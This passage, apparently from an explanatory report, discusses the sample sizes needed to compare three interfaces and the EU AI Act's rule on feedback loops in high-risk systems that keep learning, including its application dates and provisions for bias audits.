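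The number of cases should probably be higher. Comparing three interfaces in pairs gives three chances of a false alarm, and correcting for this with a stricter threshold raises the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference to about 1,170 per group. Cases from the same person are also partly repetitive. If each user contributes ten cases and the correlation between them is 0.1, 1,000 cases provide only as much information as about 526 independent ones. Sampling one or two approvals from each of many users would avoid most of this loss.

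### The EU rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act will require developers to deal with feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Under the third subparagraph of Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate, or "reduce as far as possible", the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's later inputs. They must also address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

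A recruitment tool that keeps learning from recruiters' approvals could fall under this rule. If it ranks some applicants unfairly and busy recruiters approve its shortlists, those approvals could train it to repeat the bias. Most coding and email assistants probably fall outside the rule because they aren't high-risk systems. Article 15 doesn't define what counts as continuing to learn, so it is unclear how it applies to a company that trains a separate new version on old approvals once a year.

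The rule doesn't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

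The amendments also make some audits easier. Under strict conditions, developers and users of other AI systems may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. The amendments specifically mention cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, but they do not require anyone to look for such biases.
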